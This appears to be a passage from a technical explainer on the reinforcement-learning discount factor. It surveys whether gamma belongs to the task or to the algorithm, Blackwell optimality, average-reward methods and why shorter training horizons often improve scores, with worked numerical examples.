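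Schulman and colleagues' method has a second setting, lambda, which controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. Lowering lambda biases the estimate only if the critic is inaccurate, but a gamma below 1 biases it even with a perfect critic, and more data doesn't remove that bias. Schulman and colleagues accept it because the undiscounted estimate is so noisy.

The two views lead to different choices when a researcher gets much more data. If gamma only reduces noise, the researcher should raise it towards 1, because noise is now less of a problem. If gamma stands for an interest rate or a risk of breakdown, more data is no reason to change it.

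For continuing tasks, *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan et al., 2024) takes the average reward per step as the goal and calls the discount factor "not part of the problem but an algorithm parameter". It refers readers to section 10.4 of Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*; Sutton co-wrote both works. The paper also suggests algorithms that change the discount factor during learning, which would keep changing the task if the discount factor were part of it.

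Without gamma in the task, something else has to keep the goal well defined. Schulman and colleagues assume that the total reward is finite for every policy, and Naik and colleagues use the average reward. Either choice captures a designer's real preference for earlier rewards only if the rewards themselves reflect it. Schulman and colleagues point out that this can be done by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which turns a discounted task into an undiscounted one whose rewards depend on time. Since a designer can put the discount in either place, we can't tell from the mathematics whether the designer prefers earlier rewards.

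### Discounts that change from step to step

A constant gamma discounts every step equally, even though the end of a game differs from an ordinary move. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the environment (states, actions and transition probabilities) from the task, which includes a reward function and a discount for each *transition*, meaning a move from one state to another by a given action. For example, two robots can share an office as their environment but have different tasks, with one learning to reach the kitchen and the other the conference room.

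In this scheme, a discount of 0 ends an episode. White's example is a corridor of three states in which every step gives a reward of -1. Moving right from the last state takes the agent back to the first, with a discount of 0 on that transition and 1 on all others. Rewards from the next trip don't count towards the previous one, so the returns are the same as if the episode had ended. The same algorithm can then handle both episodic and continuing tasks.

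White also used discounts to divide a taxi ride into parts. The taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination, paying 1 point for most steps and extra for turning. Turns cost twice as much with the passenger on board. White set the discount to 0.99 for most transitions and tried different values at the pickup:

| Discount at the pickup | What the taxi did | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on the pickup action | Approached from a direction that saved turns later | −7.7 |
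| 0 on the pickup action | Took the cheapest route to the passenger, then needed more turns | −8 |
| 0 on being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard | Kept returning to the pickup point | never delivered the passenger |

In the failed case, the discount cut off all later penalties each time the taxi returned to the pickup point, so driving in circles looked better than finishing the trip. Attaching the discount to the pickup action avoided this, because the taxi couldn't trigger the discount again just by driving back.

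White includes the taxi's discount of 0.1 in the task definition, but it is a training aid. White recommended such discounts to improve learning and compared the successful rides by their total reward, so the 0.1 hardly means that the second half of the ride matters only a tenth as much.

### Deriving the discount from preferences

Pitis started from the designer's preferences and asked what kind of discounting they imply. He proposed seven axioms for rational preferences over what an agent might do from a given state:

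- Someone who prefers A to B doesn't also prefer B to A.
- If A is no better than B, and B is no better than C, then A is no better than C.
- Mixing A and B with the same chance of a third outcome doesn't change which is better.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C can be better or worse than B, depending on the odds.
- Two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
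- An agent ranks its plans for what to do after an action in the same order before and after taking it.
- Following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another gets ever closer in value to following it forever.

The first four are a standard version of the axioms of expected utility theory, and allow a number, called a *utility*, to represent how good each prospect is. The sixth leads to discounting. If an agent ranks all its later plans, including gambles between them, in the same order before and after an action, the two sets of utilities can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. The constant is the reward for the action and the multiplier is its discount:

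$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(s', \Pi)\big]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the policy that the agent follows after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The axioms don't require $\Gamma$ to be the same for every state and action. It can exceed 1 on some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

Pitis gives an example of preferences that no constant gamma fits. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one path at a time but can't climb up. Staying on the high path has utility 50, the middle path 0, and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to routes that start on one path and move down later.

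In a model with a constant gamma, the value lost by waiting one extra step before jumping determines the value lost by never jumping. If waiting one extra step lowers the value by 10 and gamma is 0.9, never jumping lowers it by 100. Rewards that fit the best routes in Pitis's example therefore give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, instead of 50 and 0, which reverses their order. Pitis found the same reversal for every gamma from 0 up to but not including 1, even though the preferences satisfy all seven axioms.

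Pitis proved that for any constant gamma below 1, some reward function still makes the designer's preferred policy optimal and gives it the correct value. But to build that function, the designer must already know the utilities of optimal behaviour. The function can also rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, which matters because real agents rarely find the optimal one.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) approached the same question through Sutton's claim that all goals can be understood as maximising a total of rewards. They considered preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. They assumed four standard axioms, much like Pitis's, and also required that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1. If one history is worth 10 points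 more than another and the factor is 0.9, the difference after the added step is 9 points. The factor may depend on which step is added.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences can be represented by some reward function and some discount for each transition exactly when they meet these five conditions. The preferences therefore determine the discount, and also whether the right objective is a discounted sum, an undiscounted total or an average. Pitis allows a discount above 1, but Bowling and colleagues do not. Without that limit, the added condition simplifies to the requirement that putting the same step in front of two histories never changes which one is better.

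Some reasonable goals don't meet these conditions. A factory owner might want the highest output that keeps average emissions under a limit. A plan that breaks the limit by itself may be acceptable if a coin flip decides between it and a cleaner plan, so mixing each of two plans with the same third plan can change which of the two is better. That violates one of the standard axioms, and no choice of reward and discount fully represents the goal.

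The proofs also assume more knowledge of a designer's preferences than anyone is likely to have. Pitis acknowledges that there is no obvious way to elicit real people's preferences over such abstract prospects. His result gives a good reason not to assume that gamma is constant, but a designer can't use it to choose between 0.99 and 0.999. Researchers are still developing alternatives to a constant gamma. *AdaGamma* (2026) uses discounts that depend on the state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general forms of discounting with sensitivity to risk.

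### Where software puts the discount

The same disagreement appears in the software that connects agents to environments. In DeepMind's *dm_env*, an environment returns a discount with each observation and reward. InstaDeep's *Types* describes a copy of this design, and TensorFlow's documentation describes a similar one in which the discount must lie between 0 and 1.

Gymnasium environments don't return a discount. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* lists the five things an environment returns after each step: an observation, a reward, a termination flag, a truncation flag, and a dictionary of extra information. The termination flag has the same effect on the learning target as a discount of 0, while the truncation flag marks a time limit or another artificial cut-off. The flags can't represent the discount of 0.1 in White's taxi example, so a programmer would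 have to put it in the extra information or in the learning algorithm.

Neither design settles what gamma means. An environment that follows the DeepMind design can return a discount of 1 on every ordinary step, and the algorithm can multiply that by its own gamma, so training uses one discount from the environment and another from the algorithm.

Castro leaves the discount factor out of his definition of a Markov decision process, which fits his view that a policy is optimal only relative to a discount factor. He recommends reporting the training and evaluation discounts separately. This is useful whichever view a researcher takes, because the training discount describes how the agent learns and the evaluation discount describes what the designer wants.

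### A test for a given task

To find the evaluation discount, a designer can ask whether delaying one of two outcomes, with nothing else changed, would change their ranking. On Atari, 11 points 20 steps from now are better than 10 points now, because the score doesn't depend on when points arrive. A training discount of 0.99 reduces the later points to 9.0 and reverses the ranking, so that discount belongs to the agent. But if the choice is between 10 dollars now and 11 dollars in 20 years, and money earns 5% a year, the discount belongs to the task, because the later payment is worth only about 4 dollars today.

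The condition that nothing else changes matters. A slow taxi may carry fewer passengers in a day, but the day's total already includes that loss. The total also accounts for any risk of breakdown that the simulator includes. But if the real robot can break down and the simulated one can't, a discount may be a reasonable substitute for the missing risk.

Bowling and colleagues' condition suggests a more precise version of the test. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether the designer gets a good outcome or a poor one, and one of the two must start a step later. The designer's discount factor for that step is 1 if they don't care which outcome is delayed, and below 1 if they would rather delay the poor one.

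A designer who wants to discourage delay may not need a gamma below 1. White's taxi receives a fixed penalty at each step, which makes slow trips worse without discounting. Discounting shrinks both later rewards and later penalties. With a gamma of 0.99, a 100-point crash penalty counts as 37 points if the crash happens 100 steps from now, and as less than 1 point if it happens 500 steps from now. A designer who wants fast deliveries but considers a late crash as bad as an early one should penalize each step and keep the evaluation discount at 1.

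## When does changing the discount factor change which behaviour is best?

A training discount below the evaluation discount does no harm if the same policy is best under both. If one plan has collected at least as many points as another at every moment, every discount factor from 0 to 1 ranks the first plan at least as high. The ranking can change when one plan collects more points in total but collects them later. Howard (1960) gave a section of a book on Markov decision processes to the sensitivity of the optimal policy to the discount factor.

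### A choice between two loops

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes a continuing task in which the agent has a choice in only one state. Going left gives 1 point immediately, and going right gives 2 points after five steps. Both routes lead back to the state with the choice.

Suppose each loop takes five steps and the right loop pays on the fifth. The reward on the first step has a weight of 1 and the reward on the fifth has a weight of $\gamma^4$, so a lap to the left is worth 1 and a lap to the right is worth $2\gamma^4$. The two are equal when

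$$2\gamma^4 = 1, \qquad \gamma = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.841$$

With a gamma of 0.8, the right lap is worth 0.82 and the left lap is better. With a gamma of 0.9, the right lap is worth 1.31 and is better than the left. Repeating the laps forever divides the values of both laps by $1-\gamma^5$, which doesn't change their order.

The undiscounted total is infinite on either loop, so it can't settle which is better. The usual substitute is the *average reward*, the reward per step over the long run:

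$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n\right]$$

The left loop averages 0.2 points per step and the right loop 0.4, so the right loop is better whatever gamma the agent trains with. But if the left loop took only two steps, it would average 0.5 and be the better choice.

The longer the delay, the higher the gamma at which the preference flips. If the 2 points came 100 steps later than the 1 point, with the loops still equal in length, gamma would have to exceed 0.993 for the 2 points to be preferred. For a delay of 1,000 steps, it would have to exceed 0.9993. At the common setting of 0.99, the best discounted policy passes up a reward twice as large if it comes 69 or more steps later.

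So no fixed gamma is high enough for every task. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits this point to Schwartz and gives the example of a robot that can repeat either a printer loop, which averages 1 point per step, or a mail loop, which averages 2. The review *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a similar problem in Mahadevan's 1996 work.

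### Blackwell optimality

In the two-loop task, right is the best choice for every gamma between 0.841 and 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions likewise has at least one policy that is best for all discount factors close enough to 1, called a *Blackwell optimal* policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the critical discount, which it calls the Blackwell discount factor, as the lowest value above which the set of best policies no longer changes. It also proves that every finite task has one.

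The proof uses the fact that a fixed policy's state values solve a set of linear equations, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in gamma. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is zero at only finitely many points unless the policies are equally good at every gamma. A finite task also has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. There is therefore some gamma below 1 beyond which the ranking of these policies stays the same.

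Below the critical discount, the best policy can change more than once. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent chooses among three sequences of rewards:

| Option | Rewards on the first three steps | Discounted return | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | $1$ | 1 |
| Second | 0, 6, −8 | $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$ | −2 |
| Third | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | $\tfrac{8}{3}\gamma - \tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2$ | 8/9 |

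The first option is best when gamma is below 0.25. The second is best between 0.25 and 0.5, because discounting leaves a sizeable part of its gain of 6 but shrinks its later loss of 8 much more. Above 0.5 the first is best again, except that the third ties with it at exactly 0.75. The critical discount factor is 0.75, because an agent trained at that value might learn the third option.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also proved that even when a task has only two policies, the best one can change any number of times, at any chosen values of gamma. So a policy that is best at gamma values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 may not be best at 0.999.

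A Blackwell optimal policy always maximises the average reward, but a policy that maximises the average reward need not be Blackwell optimal. Rewards in a finite stretch of time don't affect the long-run average, so a robot that wastes its first million steps and then works perfectly has the same average as one that works perfectly from the start. With a gamma just below 1, the robot that works perfectly from the start has the higher discounted return.

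For tasks with a maximum length, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a Blackwell optimal policy also maximises the undiscounted total. It adds that for any finite collection of such tasks, some gamma below 1 is high enough for all of them. A researcher could therefore, in principle, train with discounting and still get the policy with the highest expected score, but would have to know how high to set gamma.

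### Why the critical discount is hard to find

Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a formula for a gamma that is guaranteed to be high enough, based on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the transition probabilities. The two-loop task has nine states, rewards of at most 2 and no randomness. The formula gives a gamma about $10^{-132}$ below 1 for this task, so close that standard computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. The true critical value is 0.841.

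Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) obtained much better guarantees in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* by showing that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state. This gives polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. Combining their limit on the coefficients with a standard bound on the roots of polynomials lowers the guaranteed value for the two-loop task to about 0.999.

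In some tasks the critical discount is extremely close to 1. In one of Allamigeon and colleagues' constructions, the agent can wait and lose nothing, or give up a few points for a small chance of reaching a state that gives 1 point per step forever. Suppose the agent gives up 3 points per attempt, and an attempt must pass four stages in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. An attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so it is worth making only if the discounted total of the endless reward exceeds 30,000 points, which requires a gamma above about 0.99997. By average reward, trying is better, because an agent that keeps trying eventually earns 1 point per step, while an agent that waits earns nothing.

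Each further stage multiplies the required horizon by ten. If the probability at each of the four stages were one in twenty instead, the horizon would grow from 30,000 to 480,000 steps. An agent that has never reached the last state has no evidence that it gives any reward, so it can't work out how high gamma needs to be. Naik and colleagues object more generally that the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent hasn't yet learned when it starts the task.

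Replacing gamma with a long but fixed planning horizon has the same problem. For any number of steps $N$, *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) constructs a task in which one policy is optimal for more than $N$ steps but has a clearly lower average reward than the best policy. The example depends on a transition with a probability below $1/N$, which an agent may never see in $N$ steps.

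### Training with a gamma close to 1

If the critical value is unknown, gamma can be set as high as possible, but Naik and colleagues object that most algorithms that learn discounted values become increasingly unstable as gamma approaches 1. They ran no experiments on this, but it is plausible because an error in one prediction is multiplied by gamma each time the targets pass it back one step. The error shrinks by 10% per step when gamma is 0.9, but by only 0.1% when gamma is 0.999.

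The predictions also have to be more accurate. In the two-loop task, compare going right forever with going left once and then right forever:

| Discount factor | Right forever | Left once, then right | Difference as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.20 | 2.89 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 399.2 | 398.2 | 0.25% |

At a discount factor of 0.999, going right is better by about 1 point, but both predictions are close to 400. A network with errors of around 1%, or about 4 points, can easily choose the wrong loop.

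Higher values of gamma also need more data. Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods that learn without knowing the task's parameters and whose guarantees require experience roughly proportional to the cube of the effective horizon. Raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply that amount by about 1,000, though this is a worst-case guarantee and agents may need much less. Instability can also be overcome, as the method in *Observe and Look Further* trained on Atari at 0.999. A low gamma can help an agent learn from limited data, even if it makes the wrong policy the best one.

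### When an episode should end

In an episodic task, gamma can change how soon the best policy ends the episode. Suppose the agent receives $r$ points on each of $m$ steps and then a final payment of $F$. Its discounted return is

$$r\,\frac{1-\gamma^m}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^m F = \frac{r}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^m\left(F - \frac{r}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term on the right, $r/(1-\gamma)$, is the value of carrying on forever and doesn't depend on $m$. The factor $\gamma^m$ shrinks as the episode gets longer. If the final reward $F$ is worth more than carrying on forever, the bracket is positive and a short episode is best, whereas a long episode is best if $F$ is worth less. Without discounting, the total is $rm + F$, so the best length depends only on the sign of $r$.

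With a gamma of 0.99, carrying on forever is worth 100 points when $r$ is 1 and −100 points when $r$ is −1. The table shows when an agent that is bound to finish eventually should do so:

| Points per step | Final payment | Best time to finish, gamma 0.99 | Best time to finish, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | As soon as possible | Any time |
| −1 | 0 | As soon as possible | As soon as possible |
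| 1 | 0 | As late as possible | As late as possible |
| 1 | 150 | As soon as possible | As late as possible |
| −1 | −150 | As late as possible | As soon as possible |

The first row covers Zhao's navigation task, where only discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry. In the last row, discounting makes it best to put off a final loss of 150 points, even though the agent loses another point for every step it delays.

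The first and third rows also show what can go wrong when a designer adds a small bonus for each step that a robot stays upright. In a continuing task, adding the same number to every reward does not change which policy is best, because every policy gains equally. In an episodic task, the agent collects more of the bonus in longer episodes. If the agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 for each step, a policy that never reaches the goal is best for any gamma above 0.9. A researcher who raises gamma to make the agent more far-sighted could then find that it stops finishing the task. Because the undiscounted total also favours never reaching the goal, the designer would have to change the bonus rather than the discounting.

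Discounting can change which route is best when a route's length is random. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step and can take a route of exactly 12 steps or one that takes either 2 or 30 steps with equal probability. The second route takes 16 steps on average, so its expected score is worse. With a gamma of 0.9, however, the first route is worth −7.2 and the second is worth −5.7, so the second looks better. Discounting caps the total loss at 10 points however long the route is, so 30 steps count as a loss of about 9.6 points instead of 30.

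### Changing the value of the final state

When an episode ends, the learning target normally gives the future a value of zero. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing this zero with a number, the *terminal-state value*, chosen to make the discounted return agree with the undiscounted total. This number is used in the training targets but not in the score.

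For deterministic tasks with the same reward $r$ on every step, Yin and colleagues proved that the discounted and undiscounted rankings of policies agree if the terminal-state value is below $r/(1-\gamma)$ when $r$ is positive, or above it when $r$ is negative. A value on the other side of $r/(1-\gamma)$ reverses the ranking. The usual terminal value of zero always meets the condition, so discounting can't change the best policy in such a task as long as nobody adds a large bonus or penalty at the end.

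When rewards vary, zero can be a bad choice. Yin and colleagues' example has two ordinary states and a final one. In the first state, the agent can move to the second or stay where it is, and either action costs 1 point. Staying is never worthwhile. In the second state, the agent can end the episode at a cost of 1 point or return to the first state and receive $\gamma$ points.

Starting from the first state, finishing has a discounted return of $-1-\gamma$. Cycling between the two states forever has a discounted return of exactly $-1$, which is the best of any policy. But it is one of the worst policies by total reward, because each cycle loses 1 point and gains only $\gamma$, so the undiscounted total falls without limit, while finishing loses only 2 points.

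Setting the terminal state's value to $2/\gamma$ solves the problem. Finishing from the second state is then worth $-1 + \gamma \times 2/\gamma = 1$, and finishing from the first is worth $-1 + \gamma$, both of which are better than going round.

Yin and colleagues conclude from the example that raising gamma towards 1 can fail to remove the mismatch. That conclusion is too strong, because the reward for returning to the first state is equal to gamma, so raising gamma also changes the task and reduces the reward lost by going round. If that reward stays at 0.99, finishing becomes the better policy once gamma exceeds about 0.9967. The example doesn't contradict Blackwell's result, which holds for tasks whose rewards stay fixed, but it does show that a mismatch can persist at quite high values of gamma.

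The general theorems are weaker than the example suggests. When all rewards are positive, any policy that never ends the episode has an infinite total reward. Yin and colleagues give a terminal-state value low enough that the best discounted policy never ends the episode. In a deterministic task with ten states, rewards between 1 and 2 and a gamma of 0.99, any value below about −110 is enough. But a policy that earns 1 point per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so they count as equally good under the theorem. When all rewards are negative, the theorem guarantees only that the best discounted policy does not have the worst total reward.

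For larger problems, Yin and colleagues change the rewards in stored episodes instead. They rank the episodes by undiscounted total and assign the highest discounted return to the episode with the highest total, the second highest to the next, and so on. They then spread the necessary corrections over the rewards within each episode. They report that this makes agents less sensitive to gamma and improves results when episodes are long. The method puts individual episodes in the right order, but it can still put policies in the wrong order. If a policy's results vary by chance, its expected score depends on the size of the differences between episodes as well as their order.

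### When no policy is best in every state

So far, "the best policy" has meant one with the highest discounted return from every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can choose its action in each state separately, as with a table that lists every state. A neural network must cover far more states than it has weights, so it can't represent every policy. Naik and colleagues argue that in continuing tasks, this limit leaves the discounted problem without a definite best policy.

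A small invented task shows the difficulty. The agent alternates between states A and B whatever it does, but the two look identical to it, so it must act the same way in both. Action X pays 10 points in A and nothing in B. Action Y pays nothing in A and 11 points in B. With a gamma of 0.9, the discounted returns are:

| Policy | Starting from A | Starting from B | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
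| Always X | 52.6 | 47.4 | 5.0 |
| Always Y | 52.1 | 57.9 | 5.5 |

X is better from A and Y is better from B. An agent that could tell the states apart would choose X in A and Y in B, and would do better than either policy from both states. If the agent can't tell them apart, neither policy is at least as good as the other from every state. This makes the ranking of policies a *partial order*, in which some pairs have no ranking. An optimisation problem needs one number for each candidate so that any two can be compared. "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem" (Naik et al.) points out that the usual definition of discounted optimality doesn't provide one.

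We can restore a complete ranking by giving each policy a single number, its discounted return from the state in which the task starts. If there are several possible starting states, we average the returns from them, weighted by how likely each state is. In the invented task, X ranks higher if the agent starts in A, with a return of 52.6 compared with 52.1.

Naik and colleagues considered this option and rejected it because it gives too much weight to the start of the agent's run. In a continuing task, the agent may never return to its starting states. In the invented task, X earns 5,000 points over 1,000 steps and Y earns 5,500, regardless of the starting state, but this option still ranks X above Y if the agent starts in A.

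Discounted learning with a fixed starting state is an optimisation problem, so the paper's title claims too much. The paper does show that the solution may be poor by long-run reward, which matters if the designer cares about the long run. If gamma stands for a real interest rate or a real risk of breakdown, early rewards deserve more weight and the starting state is the right place to measure from. The objection also doesn't apply to episodic scores such as Atari's, which already give each policy a single number, its expected total per episode.

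### Average reward and discounted values

Another way to get a single number is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. Write $d_\pi(s)$ for the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ over the long run, and $v_\pi^\gamma(s)$ for its discounted return from that state. Naik and colleagues give the identity

$$\bar r(\pi) = (1-\gamma) \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\pi^\gamma(s)$$

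for every gamma from 0 up to but not including 1. The reason is simple. If the agent starts in a state drawn at random according to $d_\pi$, its chance of being in each state stays the same at every later step, so it expects $\bar r$ points on each one. The discounted sum is $\bar r(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, or $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. In the invented task, Y's returns of 52.1 and 57.9 average 55, and multiplying by 0.1 gives its average reward of 5.5.

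With this weighting, gamma has no effect on which policy is best. One might conclude that any algorithm that maximises discounted values also maximises average reward. The two-loop task shows that it doesn't. These are the discounted values along each loop with a gamma of 0.8:

| Position | Left loop | Right loop |
|---|---|---|
| At the choice | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 1 step later | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| 2 steps later | 0.76 | 1.90 |
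| 3 steps later | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| 4 steps later | 1.19 | 2.98 |
| Average | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Multiplying the averages by $1-\gamma$, or 0.2, gives the correct 0.2 and 0.4 points per step. But DQN and similar algorithms are *greedy*, meaning that in each state they take the action with the highest predicted value. At the choice, left has the higher value, so they go left. The right loop's advantage comes from the four states after the choice, as the agent approaches the 2 points. A greedy choice at one state doesn't account for how going right also changes which states the agent spends its time in.

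*Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (2021) draws the same distinction between maximising discounted reward and maximising average reward. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm could use discounted values and still maximise the weighted sum in the identity. Gamma would then be only a tuning parameter, whereas with a greedy algorithm it changes the problem the agent solves.

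Other algorithms estimate the average reward directly. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduced one called Differential Q-learning. Like Schwartz's R-learning, it keeps a running estimate of the average reward, $\bar R$. It subtracts this estimate from each reward instead of discounting:

$$\text{target} = r - \bar R + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

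When rewards turn out better than predicted, the algorithm raises both the prediction and $\bar R$, its estimate of the average reward. In the two-loop task, the correct value of $\bar R$ is 0.4. A lap to the right then counts as 2 − 5 × 0.4, or 0, and a lap to the left as 1 − 5 × 0.4, or −1. Going right is therefore better, and this method doesn't require anyone to guess how long the loops are.

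Wan and colleagues tested Differential Q-learning on a queueing task with ten servers. Customers with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive at the front of a queue, and the agent earns points equal to the priority of each customer it accepts. Accepting every customer whenever a server is free earns about 2.2 points per step. Differential Q-learning typically reached about 2.6, close to the best possible 2.7, even though it kept taking some random actions. It worked well over a wide range of settings.

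They also proved that the algorithm converges to the best average reward under certain conditions. One is that the agent can get from any state to any other. If a mistake can trap it permanently, the best achievable average may depend on which state it is in. The proof also covers only agents that store a separate value for every state and action. Those agents can represent every policy, so they don't face the ordering problem that Naik and colleagues raised. For neural networks, average reward gives a complete ranking of policies, but this proof doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find the best one.

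## Why do agents often score higher when trained with a shorter horizon?

Agents have to estimate returns from limited experience, and a lower discount factor makes returns easier to estimate. On tasks with an undiscounted score, this benefit often outweighs the harm of training on a discounted sum instead. An agent that could compute the best policy exactly would gain nothing from training with a discount factor below the one used for evaluation.

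Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested how the critic's discount affects PPO's score on simulated MuJoCo robots. They trained PPO in episodes of up to 1,000 steps and judged it by the undiscounted total reward. They tried critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and averaged each learning curve over 30 runs. The best discount was always below 1, and a discount of 1 usually lowered the score.

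With a discount of 1, the critic is trained to predict the same total that the researchers used to judge the agent. In theory that should have been the best setting, so the agent must score lower because it has trouble learning to predict that total.

### Less noise in the returns

The most familiar explanation, given by Schulman and colleagues, is that discounting removes noise from the return but adds some bias. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) measured this noise on simulated robots in episodes of up to 2,000 steps. They ran partly trained policies 20 times from the same starting position and calculated the variance of the returns. Without discounting, the variance rose steeply with episode length, but with a gamma of 0.99 it stayed fairly low throughout.

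Li and colleagues list several ways this noise can harm training. The critic needs more samples to predict a noisy return, and it can overfit to one unlucky batch. States near the start of a long episode have the noisiest returns, so they can dominate the critic's loss and worsen its predictions for other states.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether noise was the whole explanation. In their standard version of PPO, the critic's target was almost always the actual sum of the remaining rewards, which contains all the randomness of the rest of the episode. They replaced it with a one-step target like DQN's. With a discount of 1, this raised the score on four tasks, which suggests that noisy targets had been a problem.

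Discounts below 1 still did better than 1. In a one-step target, gamma multiplies only the next prediction, so a gamma of 0.99 multiplies the variance of the target by 0.99², or 0.98. A direct reduction of 2% seems too small to explain the difference in score.

### Predictions that are easier to learn

Zhang and colleagues then gave the critic extra data. At each state, they reset the simulator, tried several other actions, and averaged the resulting one-step targets, which should reduce noise. The extra data had roughly the effect they expected with a discount of 0.99, but it significantly lowered the score on four of six tasks with a discount of 1. The critic had never trained on the extra next states, so its predictions for them depended on how well it generalised. The drop suggests that it generalised worse when predicting undiscounted returns.

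One possible reason is that long horizons need different features. The lower layers of a network turn its input into features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of these to make a prediction. Zhang and colleagues call training the lower layers *representation learning*. To test its role, they trained critics to predict the undiscounted sum of the next $H$ rewards. The network learns this in stages, since the sum of the next 10 rewards is the next reward plus the sum of the 9 after it. Changing $H$ changes the horizon without multiplying the predictions in the targets by a number below 1.

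They compared two designs:

- The network had only the $H$ outputs it needed, all sharing the same lower layers. The best $H$ was usually well below 1,024.
- The network always had 1,024 outputs, and the actor used the one for the chosen $H$. The longest horizon, 1,024, was almost always among the best.

Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the longest horizon was the same as no discounting. In the second design, the lower layers had to support every horizon whichever one the actor used, so choosing a shorter one could no longer make the features easier to learn. The advantage of a shorter horizon disappeared. If shorter horizons had helped only by making the targets less noisy, they should have helped in both designs. The result also fits Fedus and colleagues' finding on Atari that learning several horizons at once seemed to matter more than the shape of the discounting.

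A small simulation supports the same idea. Zhang and colleagues generated random features for a chain of 100 states, made some states hard to tell apart, and calculated the smallest error that any prediction from those features could have. On average, this error grew relative to the size of the true values as gamma increased. They calculated everything exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the result. However, real networks don't use random features, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that a higher discount always makes representation learning harder.

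### Fewer policies to choose from

Some agents use their data to estimate a model of the task, meaning the probability of each next state after each action, and then compute the best policy for that model. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that such an agent can do better by planning with a gamma lower than the one used to evaluate it, and explains this as a way to avoid overfitting.

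In their argument, the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. For each gamma, they count the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. With a gamma of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the count is one unless there are ties. As gamma rises, the set of possible optimal policies can grow but never shrinks.

In an invented task, ten states each offer a choice between action X, which pays 1 point, and action Y, which pays nothing. Elsewhere there is a state that pays 1 point per step forever and another that never pays. Y can be the better action only if it leads to a much better future than X. The largest possible difference between two futures is $1/(1-\gamma)$ points, starting one step later, so Y can be best only if

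$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma > 0.5$$

When the discount factor is below 0.5, the agent should choose X in all ten states whatever its model predicts. Above 0.5, any of the 1,024 combinations of X and Y could be optimal, and errors in the model can lead the agent to choose the wrong one.

Jiang and colleagues turned this count into a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with an estimated model. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent have $n$ samples of every action in every state. Write $|S|$ and $|A|$ for the numbers of states and actions, and $N_\gamma$ for the number of possible optimal policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is no more than

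$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A|N_\gamma}{\delta}}$$

The first term is the score lost by planning for the wrong horizon, and it falls to zero as gamma rises to the evaluation discount. The second is the score lost to errors in the model. It grows with gamma but shrinks as the agent collects more data, so an agent with more data should use a higher gamma. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on small random tasks.

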